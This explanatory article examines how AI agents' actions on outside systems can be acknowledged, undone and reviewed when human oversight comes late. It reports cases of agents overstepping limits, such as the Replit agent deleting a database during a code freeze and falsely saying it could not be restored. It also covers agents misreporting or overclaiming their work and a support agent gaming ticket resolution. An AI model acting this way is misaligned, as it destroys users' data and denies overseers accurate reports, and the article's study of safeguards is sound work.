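# Acknowledging, undoing and reviewing AI agents' actions on external systems when oversight comes late

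## Agents that act on outside systems, and review that comes later

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as changing a database, running code, paying out money or sending a message. Many of these actions affect systems that the agent's operator does not fully control, and a person often checks them only minutes or hours later. By then a user has usually received an answer ("cancelled", "refunded", "sent"), and other people and programs may have relied on it. Engineers of databases and distributed systems have studied for decades how to repair wrong or half-finished actions. Research on language-model agents is much newer and consists mostly of preprints whose authors tested their own designs.

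### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from descriptions in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which the live system must not change. During the freeze the agent ran commands that deleted the project's database. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr later explained that the agent could reach the live data because development and the published application shared a single database.

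The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data. (To roll back an action is to undo its effects.) Both statements were false. Lemkin ran the rollback and recovered the data, according to his 19 July post, which The Register reproduced in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025). Replit's own quick-start documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, explains that a rollback replaces the current branch of the database with an earlier one, so that code and data return together. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the agent had "hallucinated"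 its answer and that the company now makes it search the documentation first.

Most of the available information about the episode comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Stack pointed out that he never published his full prompts, and doubted that a project a few days old should be called "production". Lemkin and Replit agree that the data was recoverable and that the agent told its user it wasn't. That answer could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have started to rebuild the records by hand. A rollback discards all work done since the saved state, so the longer the user spent rebuilding, the more work a rollback would have erased.

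The damage was also easy to undo, because everything the agent destroyed was on one company's platform and that company kept copies. A payment already sent to an outside party cannot be restored this way. Replit has since connected agent sessions to a development database, separate from the one behind the published application.

### Basic terms

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names an operation and its details, such as a refund with its order number and amount. A separate program, the *runtime* (many papers call it the harness), reads the call, checks permissions, sends the request to the relevant service and returns the reply to the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and the harness together. This definition is useful because the runtime can hold,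 log or refuse a call however confident the model's text sounds.

An *external effect* is a change that an agent's action makes in a system or a person outside the software that runs the agent. These effects can be a small part of what an agent does. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", asked a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run contains 98 agent actions and two external effects, the renamed account and the misdirected message, which restarting the agent would not repair.

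A *transaction* is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. A program opens the transaction, makes its changes, and then either commits them or tells the database to discard them. More generally, an action *commits* when its effect becomes lasting or visible outside and the runtime can no longer simply discard it. A transaction's all-or-nothing guarantee covers only the database that runs it. If the same task also sends an email, the database cannot recall the email.

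A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's own state (its conversation, plan and notes) from which the runtime can restart it. Replit uses the word more broadly, for a snapshot that also includes the project's files and connected databases. The two senses are easy to confuse, and a reader who does so may wrongly expect that restoring the agent's state will also undo its actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that cutting turns out of an agent's prompt does not change a file the agent has already written or recall a request it has already sent.

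An *idempotency key* lets a service recognize a repeated request so that it doesn't carry it out twice. For example, if the runtime asks a payment service for a $400 refund and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the runtime can't tell whether the refund went through. If it did, and the runtime repeats the request under the same key, the service returns the result of the first refund instead of paying again. This works well for ordinary programs, which repeat a request exactly. But a language model writes its request anew each time, and Wang and colleagues warn that a key derived from the original wording may then fail to match. The service would then issue a second refund, and the shop would pay $800 in total.

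### Review before the effect, and review after it

An agent's action can be reviewed before or after it takes effect. When review comes first, the runtime holds the tool call until a person or a program approves it. The agent may stop or carry on with other work while the call waits. This delays the action, but nothing needs undoing if the call is rejected.

Such a check can be automated. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) used fixed rules to check 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) before execution. The rules caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. One reason to check before execution is that a wrong action often raises no error. In the same study, edits that located their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of files once the text had shifted by a single line. But such rules detect malformed commands, so they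 would miss a well-formed refund of the wrong order.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early description of language-model agents whose actions are reviewed after they take effect. It called this "post-facto validation", in contrast to the "pre-facto" kind. Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued that looking at what code did is often much easier than reading it to predict what it will do, which programmers know is hard. They accepted that post-facto validation lets wrong actions through. They proposed an undo for each action where one exists and, where none does, "damage confinement", a limit on what the agent can reach.

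For requests to web services, GoEX looks in a table for a call that reverses the one the agent made. If the table has no entry, the runtime asks the language model to write one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees nothing, and describe their philosophy as letting the model be wrong at most once. Even one mistake can be serious if it involves a bank transfer. Developers who need more assurance can fill the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls they vouch for. Damage confinement works through permissions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read email but not send it. Similarly, a request that mentions Slack, the workplace chat service, may unlock the Slack password but not the bank's.

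GoEX offers two modes for databases. In one, the change takes effect at once, and the model supplies a counter-operation in case the user wants to undo it. In the other, the runtime leaves the transaction open until the user has seen the result and decided whether to keep it. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but it slows the work and may make other users wait. The second mode is a compromise between review before and after an action, since the user judges a result rather than a plan but does so before the change becomes permanent.

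*GoEX* presents a design and working software, but no trial in which reviewers caught mistakes after the fact and reversed them. Patil and colleagues call their preference for judging results over checking the process "somewhat philosophical". They would rather taste a cake than read its recipe, but they concede that for an audit report one might prefer to check the process. The paper's lasting contribution is its condition for late review, that somebody must be able to undo the action or limit the harm.

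Few later systems have been publicly shown to meet that condition. *POLAR* (2026) lists two that try: SagaLLM, which prepares counter-actions when it sets up a workflow, and STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for external effects were rarer still. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) could clearly see how recovery worked in only 2 of 63 papers and product documents, compared with 40 for the tools the agents used. Neither count proves that companies lack unpublished mechanisms. Shi and DiFranzo also chose their sample for its detail rather than at random, though if anything that should have made recovery easier to find. Even a system with an undo command may fall short, since the command has to cover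 every effect that matters. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) rejects the idea that merely having such a command justifies letting an agent act alone.

### The wrong order

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle customer requests. The agent cancels an order, refunds $400 and emails the customer to confirm both. Four hours later, a reviewer reads the log and finds that the agent cancelled the wrong order. The customer still wants the goods, and the order that the agent should have cancelled is still open.

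The shop's database now wrongly lists one order as cancelled and another as live. The shop owns the database and can change the entries back, but the transaction committed four hours ago, and the shop has kept operating since. The cancellation released the goods into stock, and another buyer may have bought them. The warehouse may have packed the order that nobody wants. Each of these is a *dependent action*, one that relied on the result of an earlier action, and correcting the original entry does not undo it.

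The bank or payment company is sending the $400 to the customer or has already put it in the customer's account. The shop cannot change the bank's records. It can ask the customer to return the money, but that would be a new payment with its own delays, and the customer may refuse. Devvret Rishi of the data-security company Rubrik told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers, and anything outside an organization, are harder to reverse. GoEX's other remedy would not have helped much either, because an agent that handles refunds needs permission to make them and $400 is an unremarkable sum.

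The customer has read the email and believes it. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation*, an essay on the Replit case, that a message cannot be unread. The shop can send a correction, but in four hours the customer may have bought the same thing elsewhere. The email was an *acknowledgement*, a statement that an action had reached a given stage, and it went out before anyone had checked the action. How false it was depends on what it claimed.

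The agent's own memory is also wrong, which is easy to forget. Its notes record the request as correctly handled, and it will answer from those notes if the customer writes again. Vanlightly describes what can happen when an agent's record does not match reality. A user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. Its move commands then destroyed the files one after another, and it took the empty original folder as proof that the job was done. When asked to reverse the operation, it searched for the files in the folder that had never existed. The story rests on one user's post, since deleted, but the mechanism is clear. The shop's agent could also make the opposite mistake. If an engineer restarts it from a checkpoint taken that morning, it loses its record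 of the refund, but the refund remains in effect.

### Why the reviewer comes late

A shop could avoid all this by having a person approve every refund before it goes out, and some do. A person can approve each step of a short task, but when an agent takes hundreds of steps, its supervisor ends up clicking "yes" all day. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval leads to habit, fatigue and superficial consent, and argue that people should focus their attention before the changes that are hardest to reverse. They add that a prompt that appears after the payment or the message comes too late to count as consent.

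Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. This works well for code on one's own machine, but less well when the agent handles money.

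The same study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, offers some reassurance. Of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls itself, mostly without seeing the systems around them. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is what the shop's agent did.

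Working hours can also delay review. An agent can issue a refund at two in the morning, when the person with the authority to review it doesn't arrive until nine. Holding every refund until then would protect the shop from incorrect refunds, but it would annoy the customers whose refunds were correct, presumably most of them.

Some errors can't be seen until their results appear. The order number in the shop's case was valid and the amount matched the order, so a tired reviewer at the moment of the refund might well have approved it. The mistake shows only when someone compares the cancellation with the original request, or when the customer complains. Patil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive long after the actions, and that further changes may build on the error in the meantime. More reviewers would shorten the wait for a verdict, but they would still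 lack any evidence that appears only later.

Anyone who runs such an agent therefore has to decide what it may tell the customer at the time of the refund, before anyone has checked it. They also have to work out which of the agent's effects the shop can still undo four hours later, and at what cost. Finally, they have to decide which actions should wait for the reviewer, even if the customer has to wait too.

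## What an early acknowledgement says, and whether it is true

An *early acknowledgement*, like the shop's email to its customer, is sent before anyone has verified or approved the action. It can still be true if it reports only the stage the action has reached.

### Six stages behind the word "done"

The table lists six stages that an acknowledgement can report, and where the shop's two main actions stood when the email went out.

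| Stage | Meaning | The cancellation | The $400 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | The request has arrived at the system that handles it | Yes | Yes |
| Queued | That system has accepted the request for processing but may still drop it | Yes | Yes |
| Executed | The system has performed the operation | Yes | Not yet |
| Stored durably | The result would survive a crash or a power cut | Yes | Not yet |
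| Verified | A person or a separate program has compared the result with the original request | No | No |
| Approved | Someone with the authority to decide has accepted the action | No | No |

Actions don't always go through these stages in order. A manager can approve a refund before it runs, and some databases report a change as executed a moment before it reaches the disk. Approval doesn't imply verification, since a reviewer can approve a refund without opening the customer's request.

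Suppose the email read "Done. We have cancelled your order and refunded $400." The shop's database had carried out and stored the cancellation, so "done" was accurate for the database. The payment company had only accepted the refund, and the money might take days to arrive. Nobody had checked either action against what the customer wanted. The customer would read "your order" as the one they had asked about, but the agent had cancelled a different one, so in that sense the email was already false when the agent sent it.

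It would have helped if the email had also named the order and the goods in it. Suppose the customer had asked about order 5871 and the agent cancelled order 5817. With those details, the customer could have spotted the mistake within minutes, long before the reviewer opened the log, because the person who receives an acknowledgement often knows better than any reviewer what the request was.

### How other systems answer early

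Web services have long been able to acknowledge a request before completing it. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web services use to exchange requests, attaches a three-digit status code to every reply. Code 200 means that the request succeeded. Code 202, "Accepted", means that the server has taken the request but not completed it, and may still refuse it when processing begins. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110, edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) describes this code as intentionally noncommittal. It recommends that the reply state the request's current status and point to a place where the client can follow its progress. HTTP has no way of sending a second status code later, so the client has to check whether the request was completed or refused.

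Even code 200 can arrive before an action is complete. A payment service can return it for a refund that the same reply lists as "pending". The code then means only that the messages were exchanged successfully, and the money may not have moved.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, introduced a similar arrangement as an experimental feature in its November 2025 version. A server can answer a slow request at once with a *task*, which has an identifier, a status and a suggested interval for checking again. The client collects the result later. The status can be working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. This distinguishes running tasks from finished ones, which is enough for many programs, but no status means that anyone has verified or approved the outcome. If a tool cancelled the wrong order, its task would still be marked "completed".

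A program that saves a file can wait until the data is on the disk, which is slow, or carry on at once and risk telling the user that the file is safe when a power cut could still destroy it. *Rethink the Sync* (2006) describes a file system that lets the program carry on, but holds back whatever it then sends to the screen or the network until the data behind that output is on the disk. Nightingale and colleagues called this *external synchrony*. If the power fails before then, the data and the message about it are both lost, so nobody has been told that the lost data was safe. In their tests, the system ran within 7% of the speed of one that didn't wait for the disk at all.

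An agent's runtime could similarly tell the model that the refund is under way and let it move on to the next customer, while holding back the email. The approach works for disks because the wait lasts only seconds. If the email had to wait for the shop's reviewer, the customer would hear nothing for four hours. External synchrony also requires control over every route to the outside. The shop can hold its own email, but it can't stop the payment company from sending the customer a notice about the refund.

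*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that holds emails in this way. When the agent calls the email tool, the runtime stores the call and returns a "queued" acknowledgement so that the agent can continue working. The runtime sends the email once the actions that belong with it can all become final, and discards it if they have to be abandoned. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then writes to the traveller. The reservations run immediately and return the providers' real confirmations, while the email waits.

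The model therefore receives real confirmations for the bookings and a queued notice for the email in the same conversation. If it sums them up as "everything is booked and I've emailed you the details", the claim about the email is false, even though both kinds of reply were accurate.

### What a truthful early acknowledgement contains

Suppose the shop wants to answer the customer at 2 pm and its reviewer will look at the case by 6 pm. The shop has to give the stage of each action in its message, because the cancellation and the refund are at different stages. It can truthfully write "We have asked our payment company to refund $400" before it can write "we have refunded $400".

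An early acknowledgement also needs an identifier, such as the order number, so that the customer can see which order the agent acted on and any later correction can refer to the right statement. Without one, a customer with three open orders who is told that "your cancellation" was a mistake may not know which order the message means.

The message must then state what nobody has checked yet. People normally assume that a business has checked what it tells them, so a message that leaves this out can mislead even if everything in it is true. Saying when the check will be finished is nearly as important. A customer who knows the answer will be final by 6 pm can wait until then before buying the same thing elsewhere. The shop should also write again at 6 pm, even if only to report a delay, because otherwise the customer will take silence to mean all is well.

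Finally, the customer needs to know how they would be told of a withdrawal. A program that receives code 202 can check the server again every minute, but customers don't do that, so the shop has to contact them. If another program relies on the message, such as the warehouse's packing system, it needs a notice in a form it can process.

All this fits into a short email: "We have cancelled order 5817 (two desk lamps) and asked our payment company to refund $400. A colleague will check this by 6 pm today and we will email you the result. If we find a mistake, that email will explain how we will correct it."

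Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, make a similar proposal for software. They want an agent that claims to have completed a task to state which version the claim concerns, the conditions of the test, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. One agent in their study tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the successful test and added that startup in the real program was still unchecked.

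They also warn that if developers reward an agent only for avoiding false claims, it can score well by leaving things out or hedging everything, and the user loses track of work that is finished. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether better reports change what readers do. Customers might skim past "a colleague will check this" as they skim past other standard wording.

### Why the runtime should set the stage

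With suitable instructions, a model could write the desk-lamp email itself. But it would draw on everything in the conversation, including its own plan, and nothing ensures that what it writes about the refund matches the payment company's reply. In an example from *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of mostly synthetic agent runs for testing automated auditors, the email tool returns an error, but the agent tells the user that it sent the email.

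The runtime sent the request and recorded the reply, so it can fill in the stage by a fixed rule. If the payment service returned "pending", the stage is queued. If the review system contains no decision, the action is not approved. The model can still write the greeting and explain the refund policy, but the runtime supplies the word for the stage.

This also protects against badly chosen targets. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite a Reddit user who measured a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed the fix. It could not have done so if the ticket system had required a customer's confirmation before a ticket could be marked "resolved".

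A runtime can get the stage wrong too. Someone has to work out what each service's replies mean, and if they read a payment company's "OK" as "paid" when it means "accepted", every customer will get the same false statement. After a dropped connection, the runtime may be unable to determine the stage, and the only truthful label is "unknown". If the only labels available were "succeeded" and "failed", the runtime would have to guess.

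The text around the label also matters. A customer who reads "All sorted!" above a line marked "refund queued, not yet checked" will probably remember the first part. The shop can prevent this by using fixed wording for the whole paragraph about the refund, though the message will sound somewhat less friendly.

### How accurate agents' own reports are

All of this is necessary because agents do not reliably describe their own work. Several studies from 2026 compared agents' reports with records of their actions. They looked mainly at coding agents, because those leave detailed logs.

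In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long reading tasks that the models could complete. In each of five scenarios, an agent had to review a folder of files and report on them, for example by auditing the security of a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. The files always fitted within the text the model could take in at once. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran in their makers' own command-line programs. Four models with openly available weights ran in Claude Code.

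Smyth and colleagues used a lenient test, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in any tool's output. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model then classified the wording of the final reports. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. It did not mention the gap in another 27.5% and admitted it in the remaining 19.6%.

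Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more candid than less capable ones. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate part of the work to *subagents*, other agents that report back to them. Delegating led the agents to read more of the files, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

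The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether the false claims mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was unfinished and could have someone finish it, whereas users who received a false claim had no reason to look again.

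These rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. False claims about refunds may well be rarer, because an agent usually gets an error message when a refund fails but not when it skips a file.

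Yang and colleagues studied ordinary use by drawing 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session that had one, which left 435 reports after exclusions. One author compared the claims in each report with the agent's records, and another checked the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports had more than one. The developers in SWE-chat work in public repositories and chose to have their sessions logged, so the rate inside companies may differ.

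Yang and colleagues examined what kinds of claims go wrong in a separate sample of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. Because the sample includes only errors that users caught, it does not show how often agents overstate success in general. In the largest group, 110 claims, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In another 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as a passing test, as proof that the whole thing worked.

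Many of these reports were hard to catch because much of the work in them was real. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository and had not delivered the change the developer was waiting for. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check, though real, had tested the version before the fix. The shop's agent similarly carried out a real cancellation, but on the wrong order.

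After a user objected, resolving the problem took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent activity. The average was 12.71 minutes because a few cases took much longer. This is a nuisance in a software project, where the developer is still at the keyboard, but resolving a problem would be harder with a customer who has already closed the email.

An agent's report can also mislead a reviewer through what it leaves out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that across 5,115 SWE-chat sessions, the agent's final report mentioned on average 9.4% of the actions it had taken. A low figure is to be expected, because a summary has to be shorter than the log and the median session contained 59 actions. But a reviewer who reads only the report misses most of what the agent did. If the shop's agent had looked at three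 of the customer's orders before it picked one, its summary might well leave out the other two, which a reviewer would need to see.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the agents' stated plans. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). They compared only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so this doesn't prove that the reports were false. But it does point to a risk that an agent that planned to cancel, refund and email will write a report that follows this plan, even after finding that the payment company refused the refund.

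Both SWE-chat studies found that reports are a poor guide to the work, but the studies are not independent evidence because they use the same collection of sessions, 83% of which come from Claude Code.

Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and extracted 6,623 complaints about how an agent had handled a task. Of these, 679 (10.3%) concerned an agent that misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had not changed one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how common misreporting is, and users can only complain about the false reports they notice.

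Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of such failures to 73 experienced users. Participants considered misreported actions to be among the failures that were both severe and hard to notice, though only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Those who considered how to deal with misreporting often proposed checking the agent's work by hand. Checking by hand is sensible, but it takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

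A shop that needs truthful acknowledgements now can't count on training to provide them, though better training may eventually make agents' reports more accurate. Smyth and colleagues suspect that current training rewards the appearance of finished work, and that graders may prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI gave a similar account of false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in Smyth and colleagues' study they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

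### False reports and early reports

These findings are not a reason to avoid answering early. If the shop writes at 2 pm that it has requested a refund but not yet checked it, that remains a true account of how things stood at 2 pm, even if the reviewer stops the refund at 6 pm. But an agent that writes "I have checked this against your request" without checking makes a false report, even if it happened to pick the right order.

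Smyth and colleagues similarly define overclaiming as giving an account of the work that the agent's own records contradict, whether or not the work turned out well. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. The tests might have passed, but the agent had no basis for the claim.

The two problems have different remedies. If the shop sends false reports, it has to change how it produces them, for instance by having the runtime fill in the stage. If refunds are labelled correctly but often turn out to be mistaken, the reports are fine, and the shop has to improve the agent's decisions or review them sooner. A manager who counts both as "wrong messages" might tell the agent to word its emails more cautiously, which would make the emails vaguer without reducing the number of wrong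 orders.

### Checking reports against the log

One remedy for false reports is to check each claim against the log before the report goes out. Yang and colleagues built a program for this, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the claims in a report and looks for evidence in the agent's earlier records. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. GPT-6 Astra caught only 60% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues made the test labels themselves and caution that the labels and the detector may share some errors.

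Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success. They used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether the log supported claims that simple text matching couldn't place. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand and accepted 36%, while the model had accepted 67%. The model accepted 37 claims that they rejected, and rejected 7 that they accepted. A checker with this bias would let many false reports through. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported.

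Even an accurate checker of this kind would miss the shop's mistake. The log contains a cancellation, a refund request and an email, each with a reply showing no error, and every action the agent reported to the customer has a matching entry. These entries prove that the agent made the calls and received the replies, but not that the customer wanted order 5817 cancelled.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating claims about actions differently from claims about outcomes. An interface can link "I ran the tests" to the command that ran them. For "the bug is fixed", it should link to an action that verified the fix, and mark the claim if there isn't one. About a third of the claims in their study concerned outcomes. Yang and colleagues' cases show that the verifying action also has to check the right thing. The health check they describe did run, but on the old version.

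In the shop, a verifying step should compare the cancelled order with the customer's original message rather than the agent's notes. If the agent misread 5871 as 5817 and wrote that down, a check against its notes would miss the error. A separate program can make this comparison when the customer has given an order number. If the customer wrote "the lamps I ordered last week", a person may have to decide whether the right order was cancelled. A person may also have to decide whether the result matches what a manager approved.

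Auditing the whole log with another model is not an easy substitute. In the HINTBench tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at recognizing that a run had gone dangerously wrong, but only 36 when it also had to find the faulty step and name the exact type of failure. A reviewer warned only that the shop's agent had gone wrong would still have to find the wrong order number. The runtime can truthfully label the cancellation "executed", but not "verified" until someone has compared that number with the customer's message.

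## Which actions can be undone

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a paper on database systems, sorts actions into three kinds by whether they need to be undone and whether they can be. If a transaction fails, the system can ignore its *unprotected* actions, such as writes to a temporary file, but must reverse its *protected* actions, such as ordinary changes to database records. *Real* actions cannot be reversed once they have happened. Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings.

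Gray also counted committing a transaction as a real action. The shop's cancellation was therefore a protected action only until its transaction committed, because the database could discard it until then. After the commit, the shop could only correct the effects by running another transaction. Gray called this a compensating transaction and compared it to accounting, where a clerk who finds an error must add a correcting entry and leave the old one unchanged.

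Gray gave more everyday examples of real actions in *A Conversation with Jim Gray* (Dr. Dobb's), including drilling a hole and handing someone a dollar bill. He could ask for the dollar back, but that would be another action, and its success would depend on the other person. The shop would likewise have to ask for its $400 back and depend on someone else to return it.

This division works well inside a database, but it puts a fired missile in the same category as a hotel booking that the traveller can cancel for a $20 fee. An agent's operator would want to treat the two differently.

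### Five classes

*Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore, proposes five classes and a policy for each. A runtime can look up the class before it lets an agent call a tool.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor puts back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the changed one | Act, then notify |
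| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also covers changes to access rights and passwords | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act without explicit authorization |

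R1 is the only class that lets an agent change something first and tell a person afterwards, so its conditions are strict. A version history or a copy made before the call must hold the earlier state in full. The agent must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. For example, it may record the old value without giving the agent any right to restore it.

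Disclosure fails the last condition no matter how good the backup is. If an agent posts a list of customers in a public forum and deletes it a minute later, the forum looks as it did before, but anyone who read the list still knows what was on it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intentional delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message.

Many actions also notify someone as a by-product, as when an agent moves a meeting and the calendar emails the guests. Waghmare and Sufi classify such actions by how recoverable the change itself is, ignoring the notification. They admit that the boundary between the two cases needs clearer guidance. If the guests learn from the move that a deal has collapsed, this convention puts the action in too low a class.

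The classes don't measure harm. A $4 refund and a $40,000 refund can both be R2, though an operator would presumably want a person to review the second. The classes are also based on the assumption that the tool does what the agent requested. That assumption holds in the shop's case, since the cancellation tool worked correctly on the order number it received.

### The same action in different circumstances

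Whether someone can undo an action depends on the tool the agent used, but also on facts that a list of tools doesn't contain. *Revisable by Design* (2026), however, roughly treats each tool as having one fixed class. It classifies every action by its effect on the outside world and gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1. The ratio depends on which tools the task uses, so an operator can calculate it before the agent starts.

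Whether an action can be undone depends partly on who is acting. Suppose a shop's agent has permission to cancel orders but not to reopen them. A manager could reverse a cancellation in seconds, but for the agent it is R3, because undoing it requires another person.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on what was saved beforehand. After a command deletes a whole database, nothing is left to rebuild it from. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same systems, requires developers to write every tool in three parts, one to save whatever the undo will need, one to make the change, and one to restore the earlier state. Tools that send external mail or make payments carry the tag "unrecoverable", since no saved copy would help. Waghmare and Sufi similarly let an operator lower a tool's class to R1 if the runtime confirms before the call that it has saved the earlier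 state. If the save fails, the stricter class applies again. If a call both changes a file and makes a payment, saving the file can't lower the payment's class.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on when someone tries. The *undo window* is the period in which someone can still reverse an action, or compensate for it at a known cost. Some windows close at a fixed time, for instance when a company deletes its backups after 30 days. Others close at a time nobody can predict, such as when another buyer takes the last pair of lamps. One task can have several windows of different lengths. If the payment company lets the shop withdraw a refund for one hour, a reviewer who arrives after four hours is too late for the refund but may still be in time for the stock. People who decide how long review can wait are therefore also deciding which windows to let close.

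Research on agents has so far done little with undo windows. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the undo window is an optional field in a tool's record, and none of their experiments measured one. In *CoAgent*, the window ends when the agent's session commits, because the runtime then deletes the saved copies.

### When an undo destroys someone else's work

The longer an action stands, the more likely someone has since changed the same file or record. In Waghmare and Sufi's test of this case, an agent edited a text file, another writer then changed it, and a program tried three ways to undo the agent's edit.

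The simplest undo program restored a copy of the whole file from before the agent's edit, which erased the other writer's later work in all eight trials. The second program restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. Someone had in every trial, so the program left the agent's mistake in place. The third program compared the versions and removed only the agent's change. This worked in the four trials where the later edit was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the program stopped and left the decision to a person.

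In a test with Git, the program most software teams use to record versions of their code, an agent recorded a change and then a colleague recorded another. The test program then ran the usual command for stepping back one version, which removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk.

In a SQLite database, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also erased that row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so comparing it before and after would not have revealed the loss. An undo must remove the mistake and also keep everything that others legitimately did afterwards.

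Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts. Reopening the tab brought back text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a richer editor, while a page that saved each change as the user typed kept everything. They automated Safari differently from the other two, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Within each browser, though, whether the draft could be recovered depended on the page.

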